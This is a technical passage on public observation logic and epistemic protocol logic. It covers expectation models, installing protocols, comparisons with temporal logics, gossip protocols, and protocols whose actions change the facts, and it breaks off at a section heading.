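Temporal logics treat the past and future as part of the model, so there is no need for an update. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues connect them with POL by unfolding an expectation model into an epistemic temporal model, in which each point is a pair $(s,w)$ of a world and the word observed so far. The unfolded model has these parts:

- An arrow labelled $a$ leads from $(s,w)$ to $(s,wa)$, provided both points exist.
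- Agent $i$ cannot tell $(s,w)$ from $(t,v)$ exactly when $s \sim_i t$ and $w = v$.
- The same propositions are true at $(s,w)$ as at $s$.

The formula $\langle\pi\rangle\varphi$ is true at a point $(s,w)$ if a path of arrows spelling out a word of $L(\pi)$ leads from there to a point where $\varphi$ is true. A formula is true at $s$ in the expectation model exactly when it is true at $(s,\varepsilon)$ in the unfolded model (Proposition 14 of the article).

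This is correct only if the right points exist. The article includes $(s,w)$ when $w$ is empty or belongs to $L(Exp(s))$. In the greeting model, the Dutch world would then have only the points $(s,\varepsilon)$ and $(s,aba)$. Since every arrow adds a single letter, no arrows would connect them, and $\langle aba\rangle\top$ would be false at $(s,\varepsilon)$ although it is true at $s$. As in the article's definition of bisimulation, the condition has to refer to the prefix set and not to the complete words:

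$$(s,w) \text{ is a point} \iff w \in Pre(Exp(s)).$$

The greeting model now has seven points, four for $s$ (with histories $\varepsilon$, $a$, $ab$ and $aba$) and three for $t$ (with $\varepsilon$, $a$ and $ab$). The onlooker cannot tell the two worlds apart after any history they share, but $(s,aba)$ is linked only to itself.

With this correction the proposition holds, and more generally $M|_w,s$ and the point $(s,w)$ satisfy the same formulas. The points that agent $i$ can't tell from $(s,w)$ correspond exactly to the worlds that she can't tell from $s$ in $M|_w$. A further word $v$ leads from $(s,w)$ to another point exactly when $v$ is in the prefix set of $Exp(s)\backslash w$.

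An expectation model is thus a compact description of a temporal one. The two worlds of the traffic-light model unfold into infinitely many points, because the sequence of lights can continue indefinitely.

### Three temporal neighbours

Unfolding produces rather special models, which separates POL from three other logics that combine knowledge with time or action. Epistemic propositional dynamic logic (epistemic PDL) describes how programs change facts and knowledge. Linear temporal logic (LTL) with knowledge describes single runs of a system from moment to moment. Computation tree logic (CTL) with knowledge describes a tree of possible futures.

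| | POL | Epistemic PDL | LTL with knowledge | CTL with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can formulas name particular actions? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Can formulas compare different futures of one point? | yes | yes | no, each run has one future | yes |
| Can facts change over time? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Do agents remember everything? | always | only if one assumes it | only if one assumes it | only if one assumes it |

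Epistemic PDL has almost the same formulas as POL. Its programs are built from actions in the same way as observation expressions, though in Ghosh's definition they can also test whether a formula is true. But its models may have several arrows with the same label leaving one point. The formula $\langle a\rangle p \wedge \langle a\rangle\neg p$ is therefore satisfiable in epistemic PDL but not in POL, where one letter leads to a single updated model. Running a program may also change the facts, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, whereas the facts stay fixed in POL.

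Another difference is that a modeller using epistemic PDL must specify the agents' links at every point, including all points after an action, whereas in POL the initial links and the expressions determine the rest. Epistemic PDL is therefore more flexible, but its models can be much larger, and nothing in them explains why an action informs one agent and not another.

In LTL with knowledge, a formula is true or false at a moment of a run. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next moment, and $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does. Ghosh translates a small part of POL into this logic, the formulas with a single letter $a$ in which repetition applies only to $a$. The formula $\langle a\rangle\varphi$ becomes $X\varphi$, and $\langle a^*\rangle\varphi$ becomes $(X\neg\varphi)\,U\,(X\varphi)$, with $\varphi$ translated in turn. An extra condition keeps the facts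 constant along each run. Ghosh proves that a formula in this fragment is satisfiable exactly when its translation is satisfiable in LTL with knowledge for agents who share a clock and have perfect recall.

As printed, the equivalence breaks down in three situations:

- An agent doesn't know $p$ now but will know it from the next step on. Then $\langle a^*\rangle\neg K_i p$ is true, because $a^*$ allows zero repetitions, but its translation requires her not to know $p$ at some later moment.
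- A world expects no further events. There $[a]\bot$ is true, but its translation says that there is no next moment, and in LTL every run goes on forever.
- An agent learns something for no reason. In POL, no miracles ensures that $\langle a\rangle K_i\neg p$ is never true together with $\hat{K}_i\langle a\rangle p$. Their translations can be true together, because perfect recall and a shared clock don't stop an agent from suddenly being able to tell two runs apart.

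One can repair the translation by adding a proposition that is true as long as the world still allows the events so far, and that stays false once it becomes false. Then $\langle a\rangle\varphi$ means that this proposition and $\varphi$ both hold at the next moment, $\langle a^*\rangle\varphi$ means that they both hold now or at some later moment, and agents consider only runs where the proposition is still true. The models must also satisfy the no-miracles property for such runs.

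Even then, the translation covers only part of what POL can express with one letter. The formula $\langle(aa)^*\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ can hold after an even number of $a$'s, and LTL cannot express this kind of counting. Conversely, $\neg p \wedge Xp$ is satisfiable in LTL because LTL lets facts change. Ghosh and colleagues consider the exact relationship between the two logics unresolved.

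When there are several letters, the future branches, so CTL is the closer relative. Its formula for "on some branch, $\varphi$ holds now or later" corresponds to $\langle\Sigma^*\rangle\varphi$, and "on every branch, $\varphi$ holds now and always" corresponds to $[\Sigma^*]\varphi$. But CTL has no counterpart to $\langle a\rangle\varphi$ in this case, because its formulas don't include the action that leads to a branch.

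CTL with knowledge also lets an agent confuse points on different branches, and so be unsure what has just happened, whereas in an unfolded POL model agents can only confuse points with the same history. This restriction makes POL unsuitable for modelling a driver who misses a light, but it also makes the logic easier to handle. Ghosh and colleagues note that satisfiability is undecidable for CTL with knowledge but decidable for POL.

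## Deriving expectations from protocols

So far the modeller has written each world's expression by hand, but in most of the examples it follows from a rule. The onlooker expects $aba$ in one world and $ab$ in the other because Dutch-related people kiss three times and others twice. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues write such rules in a formal language and compute the expectations from them. Their method also covers agents who don't know which rule applies.

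### Protocols with tests

Protocol expressions have all the constructions of observation expressions, plus tests. A test $?\varphi$ lets the protocol continue only if $\varphi$ is true. The formula $\varphi$ may combine propositions with "not" and "and", but it can't mention knowledge or observations. The greeting protocol is

$$\eta = {?p_D}\cdot a\cdot b\cdot a \;+\; {?\neg p_D}\cdot a\cdot b.$$

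Agents see the kisses but not the tests.

To find out what this protocol leads agents to expect at a world, one only needs the set $\rho$ of propositions that are true there. The function $f_\rho$ replaces each test by its outcome and leaves the rest of the expression as it is:

$$
f_\rho(?\varphi) =
\begin{cases}
\varepsilon & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is true under } \rho,\\
\emptyset & \text{otherwise.}
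\end{cases}
$$

A successful test adds no event, hence $\varepsilon$. A failed test blocks its branch, hence $\emptyset$. For the greeting this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_{\{p_D\}}(\eta) &= \varepsilon\cdot aba + \emptyset\cdot ab = aba, \\
f_{\emptyset}(\eta) &= \emptyset\cdot aba + \varepsilon\cdot ab = ab,
\end{aligned}
$$

where the subscript $\emptyset$ means that no proposition is true.

The function settles all tests at once, wherever they stand in the expression. It can do so because the facts never change. Every protocol therefore has a normal form with all its tests at the front,

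$$\sum_{\rho} {?\varphi_\rho}\cdot f_\rho(\eta),$$

where $\varphi_\rho$ says of each proposition whether it is true or false under $\rho$. With $n$ propositions the sum can have $2^n$ parts, so the normal form is more useful in proofs than for writing protocols down.

Fixed facts also make some sensible rules impossible to follow. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues introduce tests with a rule for couples, to stay together as long as they are in love:

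$$(?\textit{love}\cdot\textit{stay})^*\cdot({?\neg\textit{love}}\cdot\textit{separate}).$$

Where *love* is false, $f_\rho$ turns this into *separate*. Where *love* is true, the result is $\textit{stay}^*\cdot\emptyset$, which has an empty language, because a couple whose love never ends never completes the protocol. No expectation model can contain such a world, so the rule needs events that change the facts.

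### Uncertainty about the protocol

A protocol model $A = \langle T, \sim, Prot\rangle$ represents what agents know about the protocol. It has a set $T$ of points, an equivalence relation on them for each agent, and a function $Prot$ that gives each point a protocol expression. A point stands for one way the protocol might be, so it has no facts of its own. If there is only one point, its protocol is public, or common knowledge.

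Installing $A$ on an expectation model $M$ produces the product $M\otimes A$:

- Its worlds are the pairs $(s,t)$ of a world $s$ and a point $t$ for which $f_{V(s)}(Prot(t))$ has a non-empty language.
- Agent $i$ cannot tell $(s,t)$ from $(s',t')$ exactly when $s \sim_i s'$ and $t \sim_i t'$.
- The facts at $(s,t)$ are those at $s$.
- The expression at $(s,t)$ is $f_{V(s)}(Prot(t))$.

This definition does not use the old expressions of $M$, so the installed protocol replaces whatever agents expected before. In most examples $M$ is a plain epistemic model, where every world has the expression $\Sigma^*$.

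The condition on worlds means that an installation can convey facts. For example, installing the public protocol ${?\psi}\cdot\Sigma^*$ deletes every world where $\psi$ is false and lets anything happen in the others, just like a public announcement of $\psi$ in an epistemic model.

### The café conversation

Two small models represent Kate's remark about Kathleen Ferrier. The first is the earlier model with two worlds, $s$ where Kate is gay ($g$) and $t$ where she isn't. Neither Jane nor Ann can tell these worlds apart, and both worlds have the expression $\Sigma^*$. The letter $a$ stands for the musical remark and $b$ for talk about something else.

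The second is a protocol model with two points. At $u$ the code is in use and the protocol is ${?g}\cdot a + {?\neg g}\cdot b$. At $v$ there is no code and the protocol is $a+b$. Jane can tell $u$ from $v$, but Ann can't. The actual situation is $s$ together with $u$.

All four combinations have something that can happen, so the product has four worlds:

| World | Is $g$ true? | Expression | Residual after $a$ |
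|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,u)$ | yes | $a$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| $(t,u)$ | no | $b$ | $\emptyset$ |
| $(s,v)$ | yes | $a+b$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| $(t,v)$ | no | $a+b$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Jane confuses two worlds exactly when they have the same protocol point, so she can't tell $(s,u)$ from $(t,u)$ or $(s,v)$ from $(t,v)$. Ann can't tell any of the four worlds apart. This is the same model as the one for the secret message, but here the links follow from two assumptions, that neither woman knows about Kate and that only Jane knows about the code.

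Installing the protocol changes what Jane knows before Kate speaks. The formula $K_J(\langle a\rangle\top \leftrightarrow g)$ means that Jane knows the remark can occur if and only if Kate is gay. It was false when anything could happen, but it is now true at $(s,u)$. The same formula for Ann is still false.

Then Kate makes the remark. The update deletes $(t,u)$ and leaves three worlds. At $(s,u)$:

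1. $K_J g$ is true. The only other world that Jane considered possible was $(t,u)$.
2. $K_A g$ is false, because Ann considers $(t,v)$ possible.
3. $K_A(K_J g \vee K_J\neg g)$ is false. Ann also considers $(s,v)$ possible, where Jane cannot tell whether Kate is gay.

Ann doesn't know that Jane is ignorant either, since $(s,u)$ is still among her possibilities.

In the Valentine's story, Carl's wink introduces a protocol model with two points, the truthful ${?p}\cdot Y + {?\neg p}\cdot N$ and the inverted ${?\neg p}\cdot Y + {?p}\cdot N$. Only Ben can tell them apart.

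### A logic with installation

Epistemic protocol logic (EPL) adds an operator for installing a protocol model to POL. The formula $[!A_e]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after agents have received the information in $A$, where $e$ is the point whose protocol is really in force:

$$M,s \models [!A_e]\varphi \iff f_{V(s)}(Prot(e)) \text{ has an empty language, or } M\otimes A,(s,e) \models \varphi.$$

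With $M$ for the first café model, the results above become

$$
\begin{aligned}
M,s &\models [!A_u][a](K_J g \wedge \neg K_A g), \\
M,s &\models [!A_u][a]\neg K_A(K_J g \vee K_J\neg g).
\end{aligned}
$$

One can also evaluate such formulas without building the product. Let $pre(e)$ be the formula that is true where the protocol at $e$ allows something. Let $A\backslash a$ be the protocol model that remains after $a$, in which each point has the residual of its old protocol. To find that residual, put the protocol in normal form and take the residual of each part behind its test. Then

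$$
\begin{aligned}
[!A_e]\,p &\leftrightarrow (pre(e) \rightarrow p), \\
[!A_e]K_i\varphi &\leftrightarrow \Big(pre(e) \rightarrow \bigwedge_{e'\sim_i e} K_i[!A_{e'}]\varphi\Big), \\
[!A_e][a]\varphi &\leftrightarrow [!(A\backslash a)_e]\varphi.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the café, $A\backslash a$ has the protocol $?g$ at $u$ and $\varepsilon$ at $v$. So for someone who knows the code the remark means $g$, and without the code it means nothing. The equivalences turn the two questions about knowledge into

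$$
\begin{aligned}
[!A_u][a]K_J g &\leftrightarrow (g \rightarrow K_J(g\rightarrow g)), \\
[!A_u][a]K_A g &\leftrightarrow (g \rightarrow K_A g).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first right-hand side is always true, so Jane learns that Kate is gay whatever she knew beforehand. The second means that Ann knows it after the remark only if she already knew it. Both results hold in every model, not just the two-world model.

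The same method works for observation expressions with repetition. The formula $[!A_e][\pi]\varphi$ is equivalent to the conjunction of the formulas $[!(A\backslash w)_e]\varphi$ for the words $w$ in $L(\pi)$. There may be infinitely many such words, but a regular expression has only finitely many different residuals, so the conjunction needs only finitely many formulas. Every formula $[!A_e]\varphi$ therefore reduces to a formula of plain epistemic logic. The formula $\langle a\rangle\top$ on its own has no such reduction, because the facts and links of a model don't determine what agents expect. An installation makes the reduction possible because it makes the expectations depend on the facts.

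Every EPL formula can be turned into a POL formula by removing its installations, innermost first. EPL therefore cannot express anything that POL can't, and its satisfiability problem is decidable because POL's is. But the translated formula can be far longer than the original, so the translation doesn't determine how hard the problem is. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that EPL had not yet been studied computationally and that its complexity was open.

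### When one public protocol is enough

A modeller with an expectation model may want to know whether a single public protocol explains it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call a model Boolean normal if any two worlds with the same facts have expectation expressions that denote the same language. They show in Theorem 26 that a model is Boolean normal exactly when installing some public protocol on its epistemic part (its worlds, links and facts) gives a model bisimilar to the original. The bisimulation must cover every world in both models.

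One direction of the proof constructs the protocol. For each combination of facts in the model, the protocol tests for those facts and then allows what the worlds with those facts expect. For the greeting model, this gives ${?p_D}\cdot aba + {?\neg p_D}\cdot ab$. In the other direction, if two worlds have the same facts but different expectations, no public protocol can generate the model, because a public protocol depends only on facts and $f_\rho$ therefore gives both worlds the same expression.

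The four café worlds fail this test because $(s,u)$ and $(s,v)$ agree on $g$ but have the expressions $a$ and $a+b$, so no public protocol can produce that model.

Here too, only prefix sets matter if the aim is just to satisfy the same formulas. For example, a model whose two worlds have the same facts but different expressions, $ab$ and $a+ab$, is not Boolean normal, yet the public protocol $ab$ gives a model that satisfies the same POL formulas.

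With more than one protocol point, any expectation model can be produced from some epistemic model, though rather trivially. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues start from a model of total ignorance, with one world for each combination of facts and no agent able to tell any of them apart. The protocol model then copies the structure of the target expectation model, and each of its points tests for the facts of one target world, so agents get all their knowledge of the facts from the protocol model. For example, a driver who knows from her passport stamp that she is in France would, in this construction, learn it from a traffic rule instead.

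The more informative question is whether a protocol model can produce the target from the target's own epistemic part. Example 27 of the article shows that the answer can be no. The model has three worlds:

| World | Is $p$ true? | Expression | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | yes | $b$ | to $s'$ for agent 1 |
| $s'$ | yes | $a$ | to $s$ for agent 1, to $s''$ for agent 2 |
| $s''$ | no | $b$ | to $s'$ for agent 2 |

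Some protocol point $t$ has to give $s'$ the expression $a$. But $s$ has the same facts as $s'$, so the product also contains the world $(s,t)$, where $p$ is true and $a$ can occur. At $(s,t)$ agent 2 knows $p$, because at $s$ she considers no world possible where $p$ is false. The original has no such world. The formula

$$(p \wedge \langle a\rangle\top) \rightarrow \hat{K}_2\neg p$$

is true at all three of its worlds but false at $(s,t)$.

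To rule out such cases, Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define observationally saturated models. A model is observationally saturated if, whenever agent $i$ considers $s$ possible at $v$ and some world $t$ anywhere in the model has the same facts as $s$, $i$ also considers possible at $v$ a world $u$ that has the same expectations as $t$ and is bisimilar to $s$ if one ignores expectations. Roughly, agents know nothing about the expectations beyond what follows from the facts. The model in Example 27 is not saturated, because at $s$ agent 1 would have to consider possible a world like $s$ but with the expression $a$. The only candidate is $s'$, but agent 2 knows $p$ at $s$ and not at $s'$.

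Saturation is sufficient (Theorem 29). If a model is observationally saturated, some protocol model produces it from its own epistemic part, up to bisimulation. The protocol model has one point for each world $t$, with the protocol ${?\varphi_t}\cdot Exp(t)$, where $\varphi_t$ describes the facts at $t$. No agent can distinguish the points. The product contains many new combinations of worlds and expectations, and saturation guarantees that each has a counterpart in the original model.

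The converse, which the article does not prove, fails in the café example. At $(s,u)$ Jane considers only $(s,u)$ and $(t,u)$ possible. Saturation would require her to consider a world possible where $g$ is true and the expression is $a+b$, but she knows that the code is in use, so the model is not saturated. Installing the café protocol again on the model's epistemic part, which has four worlds, produces a model with eight. If we ignore expectations, $(s,u)$ and $(s,v)$ are bisimilar, and so are $(t,u)$ and $(t,v)$. The eight worlds therefore form four pairs of duplicates, and the product is bisimilar to the original model.

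| Model | Boolean normal | Saturated | Some protocol model produces it from its own epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | yes | yes | yes |
| Two worlds with equal facts, expecting $a$ and $b$, that no agent can tell apart | no | yes | yes |
| Café, four worlds | no | no | yes |
| Example 27 | no | no | no |

Saturated models are thus those in which agents know as little about the protocol as possible. Saturation therefore excludes the cases that motivated hidden protocols, in which one agent knows the code and another doesn't.

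### Protocol models with the same effect

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call two protocol models effectively equivalent if installing them on the same expectation model always gives bisimilar results. For example, the public protocol ${?p}\cdot b + {?\neg p}\cdot a$ is effectively equivalent to a model with two points, ${?p}\cdot b$ and ${?\neg p}\cdot a$, that no agent can tell apart. Each world combines with only one of the two points, so the product has no more worlds than the original expectation model. The agents are therefore unsure only about $p$, even though the second model seems to make them unsure of the protocol as well.

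The public protocol ${?p}\cdot(a+b)$, however, differs from a model with the two points ${?p}\cdot a$ and ${?p}\cdot b$, again indistinguishable. On a single world where $p$ is true, the public protocol gives one world with the expression $a+b$, and everyone knows that either event may happen. The other model gives two worlds, one where only $a$ is possible and one where only $b$ is, and nobody knows which world is the actual one. The formula $\langle a\rangle\top \wedge \langle b\rangle\top$ is true in the first product and false at both worlds of the second.

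The definition of effective equivalence quantifies over infinitely many expectation models, so one can't check it directly. Theorem 32 replaces it with protocol emulation, which compares only the two protocol models. For finite protocol models $A$ and $B$, emulation requires a relation $E$ between their points that gives every point in either model a partner in the other. Partners must allow the same words under at least one $\rho$. Suppose $E$ pairs $s$ in $A$ with $t$ in $B$, and agent $i$ cannot tell $s$ from $s'$. Then for each $\rho$ under which $s'$ allows at least one word, $s'$ must have a partner in $B$ that $i$ cannot tell from $t$ and that allows the same words as $s'$ under $\rho$. The same must hold with $A$ and $B$ exchanged.

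The partner can differ for each $\rho$, and in the first pair it must, because the single public point corresponds to ${?p}\cdot b$ where $p$ is true and to ${?\neg p}\cdot a$ where $p$ is false. In the second pair, emulation fails because the public point allows both $a$ and $b$ when $p$ is true, and neither of the other two points allows both.

The theorem as stated needs the proviso that points with the protocol $\emptyset$ are removed before two models are compared. Such a point never contributes a world to any product, so adding one to a protocol model does not change the model's effect. But emulation still requires a partner for it in the other model, and there is none if that model consists of the single protocol $a$.

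### Old expectations and mistaken beliefs

Installing a protocol replaces all earlier expectations, so the new protocol cannot build on the old one. If a world has the expression $a+c$ and someone installs $a+b$, the result is $a+b$. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues mention ways to combine the two instead. One could keep only what both allow (here $a$), let the new protocol follow the old one, or offer agents a choice between them. Wang had already defined such an operator for public protocols. The announced protocol may contain a variable $x$, which stands for what remains of the current one. Announcing $x\cdot\pi$ means that $\pi$ starts when the current protocol has finished, while $x+\pi$ adds $\pi$ as an alternative.

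None of these operators reinterprets past events. Suppose that after Kate's remark somebody explains the code to the whole table. In real life, Ann would remember the remark and work out at once that Kate is gay. In EPL, the explanation installs ${?g}\cdot a + {?\neg g}\cdot b$ as a public protocol on the three remaining worlds. Ann still considers $(t,v)$ possible, because the new protocol applies only to later events. She doesn't know $g$ until Kate repeats the remark. To get the right result, one would have to record past events and re-evaluate them under the new protocol.

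Ann's failure to suspect a code is a separate problem. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest representing it with belief instead of knowledge, by changing her relation in the protocol model so that it leads from $u$ only to $v$. At $(s,u)$ after the remark, Ann then considers only $(s,v)$ and $(t,v)$ possible. Jane cannot tell these two worlds apart, so Ann wrongly believes, as in the story, that Jane doesn't know whether Kate is gay.

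But as with believed announcements, an observation can leave an agent with no possibilities. This would happen to Ann at $(s,u)$ if the protocol at $v$ allowed only $b$. To prevent this, the ordinary protocol must allow every remark that the code uses.

### Tests on knowledge

Many rules tell people to act on what they know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example

$$(?\neg K_i p\cdot(a+b))^*\cdot({?K_i p}\cdot c),$$

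which means that $a$ or $b$ happens as long as agent $i$ doesn't know $p$, and $c$ happens once she does. EPL excludes such protocols. The function $f_\rho$ settles every test from the facts at one world, but whether $K_i p$ is true depends on other worlds and on what has happened so far.

With the missing tests, a single public protocol could express the rule of the muddy children game. If $\psi$ means that no child knows their own state, the rule is $(?\psi\cdot\textit{no})^*\cdot{?\neg\psi}\cdot\textit{yes}$. This protocol would replace the expressions $\textit{no}^{k-1}\cdot\textit{yes}$, but one has to evaluate it step by step, since each $\textit{no}$ changes what the children know. In general, repeated tests on knowledge may make satisfiability undecidable, because they can encode unlimited repetition of public announcements.

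Such tests would also allow more models to come from protocols, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues expect. In Example 27, the action $a$ can occur exactly where $p$ is true and agent 2 doesn't know it. The public protocol

$${?(p\wedge\neg K_2 p)}\cdot a + {?\neg(p\wedge\neg K_2 p)}\cdot b$$

produces the model that no protocol with tests on facts can.

Gossip protocols are a well-studied setting for rules of this kind. Each agent starts with one secret and some telephone numbers, and two agents who call each other exchange all the secrets and numbers they have. The goal is for everyone to become an expert, someone who has every secret. In the protocol Learn New Secrets (LNS), $a$ may call $b$ if $a$ has $b$'s number but not $b$'s secret.

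LNS can get stuck. *Strengthening Gossip Protocols using Protocol-Dependent Knowledge* (van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three agents, where $a$ has $b$'s number and $b$ and $c$ have each other's. If $a$ calls $b$ first, every continuation succeeds. If $b$ and $c$ talk first, $a$ can then call $b$, and both of them will have all three secrets. But $c$ still lacks $a$'s secret and number, and LNS doesn't allow $a$ to call $c$, because $a$ already has $c$'s secret from $b$.

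The agents could avoid this if they thought ahead, and for that they need to reason about what the others will do. The paper introduces an operator $K^P_a\varphi$, which means that $a$ knows $\varphi$ on the assumption that it is common knowledge that everyone follows protocol $P$. Its truth condition considers only sequences of calls that $P$ permits. An agent who takes part in a call learns what the other has, and an agent who doesn't take part learns only that some permitted call has taken place. With this operator one can strengthen LNS in two ways:

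$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hard:}\quad & P_{ab} \wedge K^P_a[ab]\langle P\rangle Ex, \\
\text{soft:}\quad & P_{ab} \wedge \hat{K}^P_a[ab]\langle P\rangle Ex.
\end{aligned}
$$

$P_{ab}$ is the old condition for $a$ to call $b$, and $Ex$ means that everyone is an expert. The hard version requires $a$ to know that success is still possible after the call, while the soft version only requires her to consider this possible. Both versions prevent the unlucky first call between $b$ and $c$.

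Both conditions refer to knowledge under the old protocol $P$, not the strengthened one, to avoid circularity. Suppose a rule $X$ permitted a call if the caller knew something on the assumption that everyone follows $X$. Evaluating that test would require already knowing which calls $X$ permits. The language therefore allows a protocol to mention only knowledge relative to simpler protocols.

The restriction has odd effects on one network of four agents, numbered 0 to 3. LNS has 21 complete sequences of calls there, and only 4 succeed. Agent 3 should begin by calling 0, not 1. The soft version keeps exactly the 4 successful sequences. The hard version allows 3 to call 0 but then permits no more calls, because agent 2 can't rule out that 3 called 1. Nobody following the new rule would have made that call, but agent 2's test assumes that the others follow plain LNS. Applying the hard version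 a second time updates her assumption, but it also forbids the first call, because the once-strengthened protocol permits no calls after it.

Van Ditmarsch, Gattinger and colleagues prove that no strengthening of LNS succeeds on every network if all agents have the same rule and callers always know whether they may call. Their counterexample is a network of six agents. After any first call that leaves success possible, each call that LNS permits next either makes success impossible or is indistinguishable, to the caller, from one that does. On this network, 840 of the 9,468 sequences succeed, and the soft version keeps all 840 along with 112 that fail.

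The proof assumes that calls are reliable. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) allows at most one transmission error in a sequence of calls. This limit works much like a protocol, because agents use it to rule out sequences and so find out which of two conflicting values is correct. The possibility of an error also reduces what agents know. If errors are impossible, eight calls are enough for four agents all to know that they are all experts. If an error is possible, the same eight calls are not enough, even if they all succeed, because $a$ considers it possible that the last call, between $c$ and $d$, went wrong.

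### Observations that not everyone makes

In gossip protocols, agents don't hear calls between other agents, whereas in POL and EPL every agent sees every event. Recent work on related logics suggests how one might add partial observation.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give each agent $a$ an observation function $obs_a$. An event is a set of propositions, and the function removes those that $a$ can't observe. If $a$ can observe only $p$ and $r$, the sequence $\{p\}\{p,e\}\{r\}$ looks to her like $\{p\}\{p\}\{r\}$. An event in which she can observe nothing still appears as a blank, so she can count the steps. In the unfolded version of a POL model, one could link $(s,w)$ to $(t,v)$ for agent $i$ when $s \sim_i t$ and $obs_i(w) = obs_i(v)$, whereas POL requires $w = v$. This would handle the card player who whispers to one opponent, because the other opponent would see the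 same blank whichever card he named.

Modelling agents who cannot even count the steps requires a larger change. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* gives the example of friends who follow a podcast. After Alice listens to the first episode alone, she doesn't know whether Bob and Charlie have heard it. The models represent her uncertainty about the others' progress by a separate relation, alongside the usual one between worlds.

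Expectations can be changed without replacing them all, and *I Would If I Could* (2026) does something similar in strategic logic, which studies what agents can achieve by their choices. The paper's operators give an agent a new action or take one away. Some agents may learn exactly what has changed, while the others know only that those agents have been informed. The paper assumes, as is usual in strategic logic, that agents always know which actions are available to them, but EPL does not assume this.

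## Protocols whose actions change the facts

The rule that couples stay together as long as they are in love never reaches its last step in basic POL, because no action can make *love* false. But many ordinary actions change facts. Slamming a door closes it, and pressing a switch turns a light on or off. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues extend the logic to such actions, which requires a new way to derive expectations from protocols.

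### Why the tests can't be settled in advance

Let $l$ mean that a light is on, and let the letter $t$ stand for pressing its switch and $b$ for ringing a bell. Someone follows the rule "while the light is off, press the switch, and once it is on, ring the bell":

$$\eta = (?\neg l\cdot t)^*\cdot{?l}\cdot b.$$

If the light is off at the start, an observer should expect one press and then the bell, $tb$. But $f_\rho$ evaluates every test using the initial facts. With the light off, $?\neg l$ succeeds and $?l$ fails, so $f_\emptyset(\eta) = t^*\cdot\emptyset$, which contains no words. Installing the protocol would therefore delete this world, even though the rule is easy to follow there.

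The method can also permit actions that the rule forbids. It turns the first half of the rule, $(?\neg l\cdot t)^*$, into $t^*$, which allows any number of presses. But the light is on after one press, and the rule then forbids another.

### Postconditions

A postcondition describes what an action does to a proposition. For each action $a$ and proposition $p$, the postcondition $\iota(a,p)$ is a formula built from propositions with "not" and "and", and $p$ is true after $a$ exactly when $\iota(a,p)$ was true before it. The switch toggles the light, so $\iota(t,l) = \neg l$. The bell doesn't affect the light, so $\iota(b,l) = l$. Slamming a door leaves it closed whether or not it was closed before, so the postcondition for "the door is closed" is $\top$.

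An equivalent description uses a transition function $r$ on sets of facts. If $\rho$ is the set of propositions that are true before $a$, the set afterwards is

$$r(\rho,a) = \{p \mid \iota(a,p) \text{ is true under } \rho\}.$$

One applies $r$ to a longer observation letter by letter, so $r(\rho,\varepsilon) = \rho$ and $r(\rho,wa) = r(r(\rho,w),a)$. For example, $r(\emptyset,t) = \{l\}$ and $r(\emptyset,tt) = \emptyset$. One can also recover the postconditions from $r$, because $\iota(a,p)$ only has to list the sets $\rho$ for which $r(\rho,a)$ contains $p$.

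Since $r$ is a function, the same action on the same facts always has the same effect. A coin toss therefore needs two letters, one for heads and one for tails, and everyone sees which one occurs.

### Moving the tests to the beginning

Despite these changes, every protocol still has a normal form with all its tests at the beginning,

$$\sum_{\rho}{?\varphi_\rho}\cdot\pi_\rho,$$

where $\varphi_\rho$ describes the initial facts and $\pi_\rho$ is an ordinary observation expression. The difference is that $\pi_\rho$ has to take account of how the facts change along the way. To construct it, van Ditmarsch and colleagues use guarded strings, which record the facts before and after each action:

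$$\rho_0\,a_0\,\rho_1\,a_1\cdots a_{k-1}\,\rho_k.$$

If the light starts off, the rule about the bell gives the guarded string $\emptyset\,t\,\{l\}\,b\,\{l\}$. An automaton on guarded strings, a device introduced by Dexter Kozen, reads sets of facts and actions in turn. The construction has three steps:

1. Write the effects of each action into the protocol. For example, $t$ becomes ${?\neg l}\cdot t\cdot{?l} + {?l}\cdot t\cdot{?\neg l}$.
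2. Build a deterministic automaton for the resulting protocol. The automaton begins by reading the initial facts $\rho$.
3. For each $\rho$, take the part of the automaton that comes after reading $\rho$, erase all the remaining facts from it, and convert it into a regular expression $\pi_\rho$.

Erasing the facts loses no information, because the initial facts and the actions determine all the later facts.

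One can do this by hand for a small protocol by tracking the current facts and what remains of the protocol. *Position Automata for Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Silva, 2012) gives rules for finding what remains. They work like the rules for residuals, except that the action may come from the second part of a sequence only if the current facts allow the first part to finish without an action. In Silva's rules any facts may follow an action, whereas here $r$ determines them.

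Suppose the light is off. The test $?\neg l$ succeeds, so $t$ can occur as one round of the loop. The remaining protocol is still $\eta$, because the protocol allows the loop to repeat, but the light is now on, so $?\neg l$ fails and another round is impossible. The loop can end, and since $?l$ now succeeds, $b$ completes the protocol.

| Light | Remaining protocol | After $t$ | After $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
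| off | $\eta$ | light on, $\eta$ remains | impossible |
| on | $\eta$ | impossible | light on, $\varepsilon$ remains |
| on | $\varepsilon$ | impossible | impossible |

The only complete word is $tb$ if the light is initially off and $b$ if it is initially on. The normal form is therefore ${?\neg l}\cdot t\cdot b + {?l}\cdot b$.

The same method works for the couples if one adds a letter $c$ for falling out of love, with $\iota(c,\textit{love}) = \bot$. The rule becomes

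$$(?\textit{love}\cdot(\textit{stay}+c))^*\cdot{?\neg\textit{love}}\cdot\textit{separate}.$$

Where *love* is true, the expression is now $\textit{stay}^*\cdot c\cdot\textit{separate}$, and where it is false, the expression is *separate*.

The table for a protocol can become very long, since $n$ propositions allow $2^n$ sets of facts.

### The revised update

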